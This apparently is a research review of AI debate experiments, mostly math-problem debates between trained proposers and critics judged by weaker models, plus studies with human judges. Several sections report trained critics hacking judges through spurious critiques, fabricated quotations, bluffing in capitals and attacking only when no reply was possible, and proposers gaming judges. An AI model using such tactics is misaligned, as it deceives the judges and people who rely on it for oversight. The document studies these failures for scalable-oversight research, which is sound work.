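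One published critique makes a good objection in under 100 words. Three positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* have a product of 1. Their sum *E* and the sum of their reciprocals *F* add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of *E* × *F*. The proposer observed that *a*, *b* and *c* are the roots of a cubic equation, which must therefore have three positive roots. But it checked only a weaker condition, that the slope of the curve is zero somewhere. This gave a smallest *E* of about 3.62 and an answer of about 15.86.

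The critic replied that *E* couldn't be that small, because at this value the cubic has only one real root. The judge confirmed this with a short calculation. At the proposer's value, all three roots could be real only if they were equal. Since their product is 1, each would have to be 1, and *E* would be 3, not 3.62. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97, so the wrong answer was close enough to look plausible. The critique gave the judge a single point to test, though it didn't make the solution any clearer.

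In another transcript, the judge accepted a clear solution despite a bad critique. The problem asks when log₂ *x*, 1 + log₄ *x* and log₈ 4*x* form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The proposer found *x* = 64 and *x* = 1/4, checked both by substitution, and dealt separately with *x* = 1, where the first term is zero. The critic claimed that this contradicted the rest of the argument. The judge put *x* = 1 into the three terms, got 0, 1 and 2/3, saw that multiplying 0 by a ratio can't give 1, and sided with the proposer.

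This fits the theoretical case for clear writing, since the judge could check the disputed step on the page, but one transcript can't show how often that happens. The critic also chose its target badly. For *x* = 1/4 the terms are −2, 0 and 0, and a reader might well question whether they form a geometric sequence.

### Critics that win without finding an error

The default instructions told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as critics prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. The reward had overridden the instruction, because a critic that agrees with the proposer gets almost no reward.

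The other 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, used open models, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as both debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. The experiment compared debates of two and four turns with RLVR and with consultancy, here meaning the same game without a critic. With the Llama judge, debate produced more accurate proposers than consultancy but less accurate ones than RLVR. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the methods performed about the same, presumably because that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

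These results come from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompt. After about 50 training steps of the four-turn game, the Llama judge started to reject correct solutions much more often. The critic had learned to make spurious critiques, condemning every solution in harsh, emotive language as incomplete or not a proper proof, without identifying an error. It also learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

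The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway. This can happen because the learning procedure compared each solution's reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. Most correct solutions are rejected, but they still earn more reward on average than incorrect ones, so the proposer learns to produce correct solutions.

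DeepMind saw something similar when it prompted the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic made false claims of arithmetic errors, the judge accepted them, and the proposer still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. Proposals can therefore become more accurate even when the judge is misled, so greater accuracy isn't evidence that they have become easier to check.

A spurious critique also gives the proposer poor guidance about how to write. The proposer can answer an objection to a particular missing step by adding the step. But if the critic calls every solution incomplete, adding detail won't stop the objection, and the proposer can gain only by finding whatever leads the judge to reject it. That might equally be a fuller explanation or a more confident tone.

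Kenton and colleagues think the two experiments differ partly because MATH was too easy for the Qwen model, which had nearly mastered both solving the problems and judging the answers. The other team limited the length of the debaters' reasoning, in effect weakening the model so that training could improve it. DeepMind's problems left the proposer and the critic more room to get better at mathematics. But DeepMind's critics also dominated the game until the team restricted them, so problem difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

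### Word limits and their cost

In preliminary runs without a word limit, DeepMind's critics wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge tended to believe longer ones. The critic soon won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team imposed the word limits and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Training became stable, and peak accuracy was similar whether the limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, although critics with 150 words became more aggressive and used more bold text.

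Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* lists preventing judge hacking as an open challenge.

The critics still used dramatic language despite the limits. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues report that the critic identified real mistakes when there were any, but also wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution for its "catastrophic" flaw. They wanted the critic to act like a defence attorney, who argues the case as strongly as possible whoever is right, and they admit that the trained critic fell short of this.

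A word limit also protects errors that take a long time to explain. The mistake about the cubic took a few sentences, but another solution might rest on a subtle wrong assumption that a weak judge would need a page of explanation to understand. A critic with 100 words would have to leave most of that out. The proposer is then less likely to be penalized for errors that are hard to explain, which works against the aim of making reasoning checkable.

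The rules kept the critiques short, so their length is not evidence of whether debate rewards concise argument. The solutions had no word limit, and without a limit, training favoured longer text.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues also tried a judge that was too weak to solve the problems alone. They turned off its private reasoning and told it to answer in fewer than 50 words. The baseline proposer then hacked it faster. This matches the direction of a trend that *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found among judges from one model family.

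Training with this judge made the critic less clear, although one might have expected the reverse because this judge should have depended more on the debaters' explanations. The critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, with bold text and capitals for emphasis. Nearly all of its valid objections concerned copying errors. The judge could see the solution and could have checked the quotations against it, but it was easily swayed. These debates also had no program to check every quotation, as the QuALITY debates did.

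Adding a rebuttal helped with the weakened judge, though it had made no difference with the ordinary one. The MCC held up best in the rebuttal game, next best with a single critique, and worst with no critic, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Accuracy in the rebuttal game with the weakened judge came close to that in the one-critique game with the ordinary judge.

In one of these debates, the proposer had to solve *x*^*y* = *y*^*x* with *y* = ¾*x* and correctly found *x* = 256/81 and *y* = 64/27. The critic named no error and only urged the judge to look carefully at a passage about where (ln *t*)/*t* rises and falls. The proposer replied that this analysis was standard, and the judge sided with it. The passage was unnecessary, because substituting one equation into the other gives the answer directly. The solution also checked its result in the original equation and sketched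 a second derivation, so a weak reader had three ways to become convinced. The theory of prover–estimator debate requires this redundancy, but it is unknown whether training produced it.

The rebuttals were not very clear either. The proposer also started using bold text and capitals and accusing the critic. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless saw the proposer's first turns improve in this game and the judge focus on the mathematics again. They call this a tentative reason for optimism.

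A right of reply could make solutions more legible or less. It protects a clear solution from a critic's bluffs, but it also lets the proposer leave something unclear in the first turn, which is all the user would see, and explain it only if the critic objects.

### Enforcing small steps

If small steps are easier to check, a developer might require them directly. Kenton and colleagues did this in a version of the baseline where the proposer had to number its steps and keep each under a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and later fell faster.

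They suspect that the format took up capacity that the proposer needed for mathematics. That is plausible, although the proposer could still reason privately before writing. Alternatively, numbered steps may make an argument look checked. In the earlier odd-number example, solution (c) would be at least as easy to accept if "98 ÷ 2 = 49, so there are 49 terms" were on its own line.

This version had no critic, so the failure isn't evidence against small steps in general. The theoretical protocols that break an argument into steps rely on an opponent to identify the false step. A numbered solution might help a critic do this within a tight word limit, but DeepMind didn't report a run with both numbered solutions and a critic.

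Another variation showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The proposer could have gained from writing well here, since the judge could choose between two solutions with the same correct answer only by their presentation. Instead, the proposer hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness, which didn't help it tell right from wrong. Judging two cases side by side had helped in the QuALITY experiments, but there exactly one answer was always right. Two attempts by the same proposer could both be right or both be wrong, and the judge still had to choose one.

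Preliminary runs of debate that allowed draws, or that used a critic with fixed weights, also performed about the same as the baseline or worse. Kenton and colleagues take this to mean that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, although they note that an experiment that selected critiques without training the critic found little benefit from improving the critic.

### Knowing the truth and getting it across

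In ordinary debate training, the critic has no reason to help the judge accept a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran two side experiments in which they froze the proposer and used the answer key to reward the critic. In one, they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether the solution was right. In the other, they rewarded it when the judge reached the right verdict after reading what it wrote, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack incorrect ones.

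The critic learned the first task reasonably well and the second only slowly. It could therefore tell good solutions from bad, but had trouble using this ability to write text that changed the judge's verdict. Possible reasons include a judge that was too inconsistent to learn from, or one that held too firmly to its initial verdict.

This result is discouraging for legibility because the reward was as close as possible to what one would want. The model earned it only by leading a weaker judge to the correct answer, and it struggled to do so even though it usually knew that answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exposing a mistake may be easier than getting a judge to adopt a correct conclusion. However, they did not analyse what the critics wrote, so the critiques may have been perfectly clear and the problem may have been that the judge did not respond to them.

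### A verdict on the answer, not the reasoning

DeepMind instructed its judge to rule on the final answer, so a solution with the right answer was supposed to win even if its reasoning was faulty. The only exception was that a solution should lose if it relied on an advanced result without proving it.

If the judge finds a flaw, it can't simply reject the solution, because the answer may still be right. It may have to work out the answer without any help from the argument. Kenton and colleagues point out that this removes some of the advantage that debate has in theory, where refuting one step decides the debate.

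A transcript from the test in which the proposer was prompted to give wrong answers shows the difficulty. The problem asks for the smallest whole number *n* such that *n* and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, each rounded down, are all different. The proposer's method found no solution, and it then gave 1,024 with no explanation. The judge identified the gap but tested the answer anyway. It miscalculated the eighth root and asserted that 1,024 was the known answer to this competition problem. Only after correcting its arithmetic did it find that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. It eventually rejected the solution, after much more work than the argument deserved.

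(After further training, the proposer reached about its usual peak accuracy despite this prompt. Kenton and colleagues think that solving the problems correctly was simply the easier way to win.)

Scoring only the answer also weakens the incentive to write clearly. Suppose a proposer writes two solutions with the same correct answer, one easy to follow and one full of gaps. If the judge can't solve the problem itself, it might give the clear solution seven votes out of eight and the other five. The rewards would then be 0.875 and 0.625, and training would favour the clear solution. If the judge can solve the problem itself, it should give each solution all eight votes, and training would favour neither. The judge in the main experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems without help, so on many of them the clarity of the solution may have had little effect on its votes.

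The incentive is therefore strongest on problems the judge can't solve, which are also the ones where the judge is easiest to fool. A critic that wins votes by pointing to a gap in a correct solution lowers the judge's MCC, but it may also teach the proposer to fill such gaps. Unlike OpenAI's timed test with people, neither experiment tested whether readers could tell correct finished solutions from incorrect ones without the critiques.

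## Experiments that select winning arguments without training

Training two debaters is expensive, and when both learn at once it is hard to tell which of them caused a change. Several groups have therefore had models write many arguments, without changing the models' weights, and kept the arguments that won. This shows which of the arguments a model can already write would win the judge's verdict, but not what the model would learn to write if it were trained. The experiments measured accuracy, not clarity. They are most useful for showing how the judge used critiques, since it sometimes used one to check a step and sometimes believed the critic without checking.

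### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question, and experimenters keep the one the judge scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for answers that the judge scores highly.

Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99 and is equally likely to write any of four solutions: the three from the earlier example and a bare guess. The judge's scores here are invented.

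| Solution | Score without a critique | Score after a critique |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Pairs off the terms, gets 2,500 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| (b) Appeals to symmetry, gets 2,500 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| (c) Miscounts the terms, gets 2,450 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Guesses 2,600 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A single sample is right half the time. With best-of-10 and no critic, (c) wins whenever it appears at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, so the selected solution is right only about 6% of the time. Adding the critique leaves the solutions themselves unchanged, but a wrong one can then win only if neither (a) nor (b) appears in ten samples, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

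Best-of-N misses strategies that the model almost never tries. If a trick for fooling the judge appears in one sample out of 10,000, best-of-10 has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Training could make the trick common by rewarding it each time it appeared. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it can't show a habit spreading from one question to the next, as the made-up approval did in DeepMind's baseline. So a good result from best-of-N is weaker evidence about training than a bad one.

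### Pixels and hidden stories

In the first debate experiment, in 2018, Irving and colleagues had two agents compete to convince a judge about a picture of a handwritten digit. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only the few pixels the agents chose to reveal, and there were no written arguments. Compared with random pixels, the agents' choices raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This shows that competing agents pick informative evidence, but not that a single agent would have done worse.

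*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) applied best-of-N to debates about the QuALITY stories, which the judge could not read. The debaters wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, also without the story, picked the most persuasive. With the strongest selection, model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate.

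Selection made debaters better at arguing for either answer, but it helped the side with the correct answer more, so the judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. With consultants, the judge became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Part of this difference may come from the judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If half the consultants are defending a wrong answer, a judge that believes nearly all of them will be right about half the time.

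Khan and colleagues say their results hold only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. When people reached the wrong verdict after a debate, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. So persuasion here seems to have depended largely on finding the right passage, as it did for the trained debaters on the same questions.

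### When the judge can see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge lacks ability rather than information. They used nine sets of questions. Some relied on an article hidden from the judge, while others covered mathematics, logic, science and similar subjects with nothing hidden. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, which wrote four versions of each argument and picked the most persuasive. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy with an assigned answer, but the judge answering alone was a harder baseline to beat.

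When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than alone. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debates (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 had no significant gain. Gemma 7B did better alone, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as capable as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn anything from the debates.

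Selecting the most persuasive of four arguments did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, even though the ratings suggested that it made the debaters more persuasive. The paper calls this a "mildly negative sign" for debate training. It is also a mildly negative sign for legibility, because a judge limited by ability should have benefited if the most persuasive arguments were also the easiest to check. But four arguments are few to choose from, and the debater model chose among them, so the judge may not have found the same ones persuasive.

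Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict either had no effect on its accuracy or reduced it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge follows its own reasoning and disregards better reasoning from the debaters. If so, a judge can also fail by relying too much on its own checks.

An opponent helped most when the first debater was wrong. In the version where the first debater picked its own answer, judges noticed wrong answers much more often in debate than in open consultancy, but accepted somewhat fewer right ones. A reward from debate is therefore less likely than one from open consultancy to reinforce a model's existing mistakes.

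### Varying the pressure on each player

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment measured whether the selected solutions were correct, which is closer to what a developer wants from training than the judge accuracy measured in the 2024 experiments. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic on 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong or got right only some of the time. The questions came from competitive programming, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The main judge was a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B. It answered "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct, and its score for the solution was the probability it gave to "yes".

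For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions and the critic wrote 50 critiques of each one. The selection then worked backwards:

1. For each solution, the critic's best-of-*m* favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most. This gives the solution an expected score.
2. The proposer's best-of-*n* favours the solutions with the highest expected scores.
3. An answer key shows how often the selected solution is correct.

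The team did not need new samples for each level of pressure. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom in a pool of *K*, the probability that best-of-*n* selects it is

(*r*/*K*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*K*)ⁿ.

In the example above, (c) ranks fourth of four without a critique, so best-of-10 selects it with probability 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, as before. The team could therefore increase *n* while keeping *m* at 1, or the reverse. Varying them separately is impractical in training. The experiments cost less than a series of training runs, but adding 20 rebuttals to each critique still took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and cost around $500 per question.

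Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming questions raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic countered this on the programming and Lean questions. On ARC-AGI-1, selecting arguments by the judge's scores raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference on any of the three kinds of question.

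This seems to conflict with DeepMind's view that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Both may be right, because a proposer in training has thousands of steps to learn how to get past a fixed critic, while best-of-N stops after a few samples. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its estimates become noisier as selection on the critic increases, so it could have missed a small benefit.

A follow-up analysis posted under the write-up suggests why ordinary critiques were enough. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques of the same solution helped a lot, and picking the harshest critique added little further improvement, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. Much of the critic's value may therefore have come from making a noisy judge more consistent, which wouldn't require the judge to understand the solutions any better.

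Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming and ARC-AGI-1 but reduced it on Lean, where the proposer won more often despite being right less often. A weak judge presumably can't tell whether a line of Lean code does what the proposer says, so a confident defence of a broken proof can persuade it. For Lean, letting the proposer think for longer worked better than adding debate. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal protected a weakened judge during actual training.

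To save money, the team had turned off Sonnet's private reasoning. The critic therefore had to look for errors in text that the judge could read, and it often announced several flaws and withdrew them before it found a real one. The team reports that the judge would by then be very suspicious of the critic. A critic that could think first and then write only the valid objection would be easier to believe and follow.

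### A winning critique with the wrong number

One of the published examples shows how a critique can reach the right verdict without a valid check. In the problem, a walker starts at the centre of a tree with *N* arms, each *M* steps long, and moves at random. The task is to find the expected number of moves until the walker has visited every point. The proposer guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) because it gives the right answer, 20, for the one sample case in the problem.

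The weaker of two critiques tested the formula on two arms of length 1. It calculated that the walker needs 6 moves on average, as the formula predicts, and concluded that the formula was accidentally right again. The judge then gave the proposer a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critique tested the same case, got 4 instead of 6, and concluded that this "definitively breaks the formula", after which the judge's score for the proposer fell to zero.

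Neither critic calculated the case correctly. The first move always reaches one of the two ends. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two moves, back to the centre and out again, and succeeds half the time. Reaching it therefore takes four more moves on average, for a total of 5. The stronger critique was right that the formula is wrong, but the counterexample that won the debate also contains an error.

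The judge had to answer in one word, so it had little chance to do this calculation. When the team let the judge reason first on programming questions, accuracy rose without a critic, but the results with a critic barely changed. The critique was specific and easy to follow, and named a small case that a reader could work out by hand. These qualities make a critique easier to check, but they can also persuade a judge to accept it without checking.

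### When a critique helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. They paired a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same model family, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge. The proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, and the critic could agree or disagree with it. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

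The judge's score was its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score falls when the judge gives that verdict wrongly or fails to give it where it should. For example, the Opus proposer's puzzle solutions were right 60.8% of the time. A judge that agreed with all of them would also be right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378 because it would never identify a wrong solution.

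Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings and had no effect in the other two. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong solutions. On programming problems, consultancy still scored lower than debate even with a second consultant to match debate's computing power.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 for each pairing, with the debater named first.

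| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Solution and proposer's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, programming | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
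| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, programming | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

A single critique did about as well as a full debate wherever debate clearly helped, as in the first four rows. Rebuttals added little, although Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

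The mathematics rows are the most relevant to legibility. In all three, the judge did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the solution alone. The weak judges agreed with wrong solutions more often after reading the defence, which suggests that the more capable model's explanation did not make the solutions easier to check. For the gpt-oss pair, the judge did as well with the solution alone as with debate, so debate's apparent benefit over consultancy in mathematics reflects the harm done by the defence.

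A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it gives higher scores to judges that divide their verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures. Debate still beat consultancy by about 11 points on puzzles, 7.6 points on programming for the larger Qwen pair, and 2.5 to 5 points on mathematics for the two stronger pairs. The same commenter thought that a critic free to agree was more like an assistant grader than an opponent. This freedom limits what the results can show about debate training, because there a critic loses reward by agreeing.

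### Checking a critique or taking the critic's word

In their original five pairings, Elasky and colleagues found two differences between those that benefited from debate and those that didn't. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to work through the problem itself. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims, which they describe as treating the critique as testimony instead of a claim to verify.

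The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had done its own derivation. In the three pairings that benefited, it did so at least 91% of the time when there was a critic. The smaller gpt-oss model and Qwen3-4B did so less often with a critic than without one. The gpt-oss model's rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debates and 16% with just one critique, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 67% in consultancy to 53% in debates and 25% with one critique.

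The later results make the successful pairings look less impressive. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right about a solution and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564. Some of the drop must come from harder questions, since critics make more mistakes on those. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from judges "rubber stamping" a better-informed critic, even though the prompt told them to verify the solution themselves.

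This is hard to reconcile with the larger Qwen judge doing its own derivation in 98% of the reviewed debates. The discrepancy may arise because the review covered only correct verdicts, so it could not show what the judge did when the critic misled it. The judge may also have written derivations that led to the critic's conclusion without really testing it, much as DeepMind's judge did with the proposer's argument in the secretary problem. A better test would be to plant a false critique and see whether the judge's derivation exposed it.

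Telling judges that a source may be wrong can make them check more. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), model judges relied on a supplied record and missed faults where the record had gaps. After a warning that the record was incomplete, or a note that presented it as less authoritative, three of the four judges went back to the underlying texts and caught most of what they had missed, but their false alarms also rose again. The judges seem to have shifted their trust from the record to the texts without learning to weigh the two.

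Training would reward different things depending on whether the judge checks the reasoning or trusts the critic. Solutions (a) and (b) for the odd numbers both reach 2,500, so a capable critic that is free to agree would endorse both. A judge that copies the critic would then reward both equally, and the proposer would gain nothing from writing the clearer one. Only a judge that tries to follow the steps has a reason to prefer (a). If the critic is rewarded for attacking, a judge that copies it will reject both solutions, which is why spurious critiques worked in the mathematics experiments. A judge that gives in easily can also abandon correct answers, as a Claude Sonnet 4 judge did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

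A critique therefore pushes the proposer to write clearly only if the judge checks it against the solution. A critique such as "There are three terms in 1, 3, 5 but only two gaps" directs the judge to a particular line of (c), while "I have verified that this is wrong" does not, even when it is true and leads to the right verdict.

### Judges that learn whom to trust

In 2026, another group rebuilt the 2018 image game to test whether a judge trained for debate would use the opponent's evidence. Each image had 36 cells, and the judge saw four. The agents chose their moves by searching through possible plays. The group controlled how hard they searched with a quantiliser, which picks at random from an agent's best options instead of always taking the top one. Unlike the original, this version compared debate with consultancy.

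The group first used a frozen judge trained on random cells. As the consultant chose its cells more carefully, it named the correct digit less often, because it found rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. On a version of the digits altered to remove simple statistical cues, its accuracy fell from 94.7% with random cells to 72.0% with selection at full strength. With an opponent choosing half the cells, accuracy stayed at about 93%. But debate was never much better than averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of four cells, so the opponent mainly kept the agent away from misleading evidence. This resembles the averaging effect in the follow-up to Arcadia Alignment's experiment.

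The group then trained judges on the plays from each game, using the true labels. When the judge could see the agent's claimed digit, consultancy reached 94.4% on ordinary digits and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. No form of debate clearly beat consultancy on any of the images tested. The trained judges learned to accept the agent's claim nearly every time. This worked because they also learned to mark down claims that the visible cells contradicted, so the agent had nothing to gain from most lies.

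A judge that accepts most claims isn't necessarily judging badly, since it can still reward honesty if it catches enough of the false ones. However, these judges learned how much to trust claims from an answer key, which isn't available for the tasks debate is meant for.

The group also let the agents attach one bit of information to each cell, as a minimal form of argument. These bits could have helped the judge interpret the evidence. But the agent making the claim mostly used its bits to repeat that claim, which the judge could already see, and accuracy hardly changed.

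## Human judges: clear arguments and persuasive errors

Legible reasoning is meant for people, who don't necessarily make the same mistakes as model judges. In several experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single advocate who was wrong half the time. It is less clear that judging after a debate is more accurate than simply believing a good model. When researchers trained models for human approval with no opponent, people accepted more wrong answers, and some of the models' output became harder to read.

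### Short debates and skilled debaters

The first tests of written debates with people found no benefit. Parrish and colleagues reported them in two 2022 papers, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. People who knew a QuALITY story wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole story, then chose between the two answers. The arguments didn't measurably improve their choices, and neither did a second round of counter-arguments. Passages selected from the story did help.

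A year later, Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question, and their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Their debaters were more skilled and included members of New York University's debate team, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Their judges could ask questions and end the debate when ready, whereas Parrish's readers got a fixed text.

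Michael and colleagues also used a baseline that was easier to beat, a consultant who defended the wrong answer half the time. Parrish and colleagues had compared debate with giving judges no arguments, so the two results don't contradict each other. Khan and colleagues later compared debate with no help, using model debaters. People were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate.

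The judges' mistakes suggest how an opponent helps. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, a problem that Zhang and colleagues also highlight. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Mistakes by the honest debater caused 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, and these should become rarer as debaters improve. Skill had opposite effects in debate and consultancy. Judges did better with human debaters than with less skilled model debaters, but worse with human consultants than with model consultants.

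Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies, probably because a judge who sees the decisive quotation early has less reason to keep asking questions, not because the debaters wrote more clearly.

Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions both debaters might do best by making arguments too complex for the judge to follow, leaving the judge unable to decide. Their questions were a mild test of this risk, because everything in dispute came from a few thousand words of ordinary prose.

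### Readers who start out wrong

The judges in that experiment had no strong opinion before a debate began. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, tested whether a debate can correct people who already lean the wrong way. The questions concern technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft, and each one offers two statements. For example, either the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market, or it funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights weren't viable. (The first is correct.)

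Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence both before and after the debate. They had no source text and were not allowed to look anything up.

The study had 507 participants in five set-ups, but the main result comes from the 92 who answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) to 57.6% (53 people), with p = .028. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead, and their accuracy went from 51.25% (41 people) to 48.75% (39 people).

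| | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 4 of the 38 who started right | 19 of the 54 who started wrong |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 18 of the 41 who started right | 16 of the 39 who started wrong |

The consultants changed more minds, but about equally in both directions. They also raised people's confidence more, from an average of 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate. Among people who had read a debate, including those in the group experiments, confidence was some guide to accuracy. Raising the minimum confidence to 85 points increased accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, although only about a quarter of the answers met it.

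The pattern of switching is better evidence for debate than the final accuracy. The debate group's final accuracy was 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. It was about 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, but that difference could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The debate group also started about 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

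Requiring each debater to keep to a general position on the technology probably made the wrong arguments easier to reject. The debater defending the false statement about American policy had to argue as if supersonic airliners had never worked. In the published opening round, it wrote that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", while its opponent pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A debater free to choose its position could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the government did. Training debaters to win would presumably favour such concessions, but Carro and colleagues only prompted theirs.

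They also tested whether the effect of a debate carried over to related questions. A further 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered another about the same technology, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had followed the debate about Concorde should have been able to work this out. Accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance. The benefit may have carried over, but the experiment was too small to show it.

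Model judges' accuracy on the same debates followed a different pattern. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068, so the fall may be chance). Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Even after its fall, Sonnet was right far more often than the people were, so these results don't show that people are better at checking arguments. Carro and colleagues think the models had little to learn from the debates because they already knew many of the facts from their training data, whereas people knew less and could learn more.

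The team also gave models a false belief through the prompt. A Sonnet judge with such a belief was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, whereas people who started with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%. But the prompt told the model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons. The first instruction may partly explain why the judge didn't change its mind more often.

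### Strong beliefs and a wrong advocate

Most people have a stake in COVID-19, unlike exascale computing. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. Copies of GPT-4o debated factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The debaters could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

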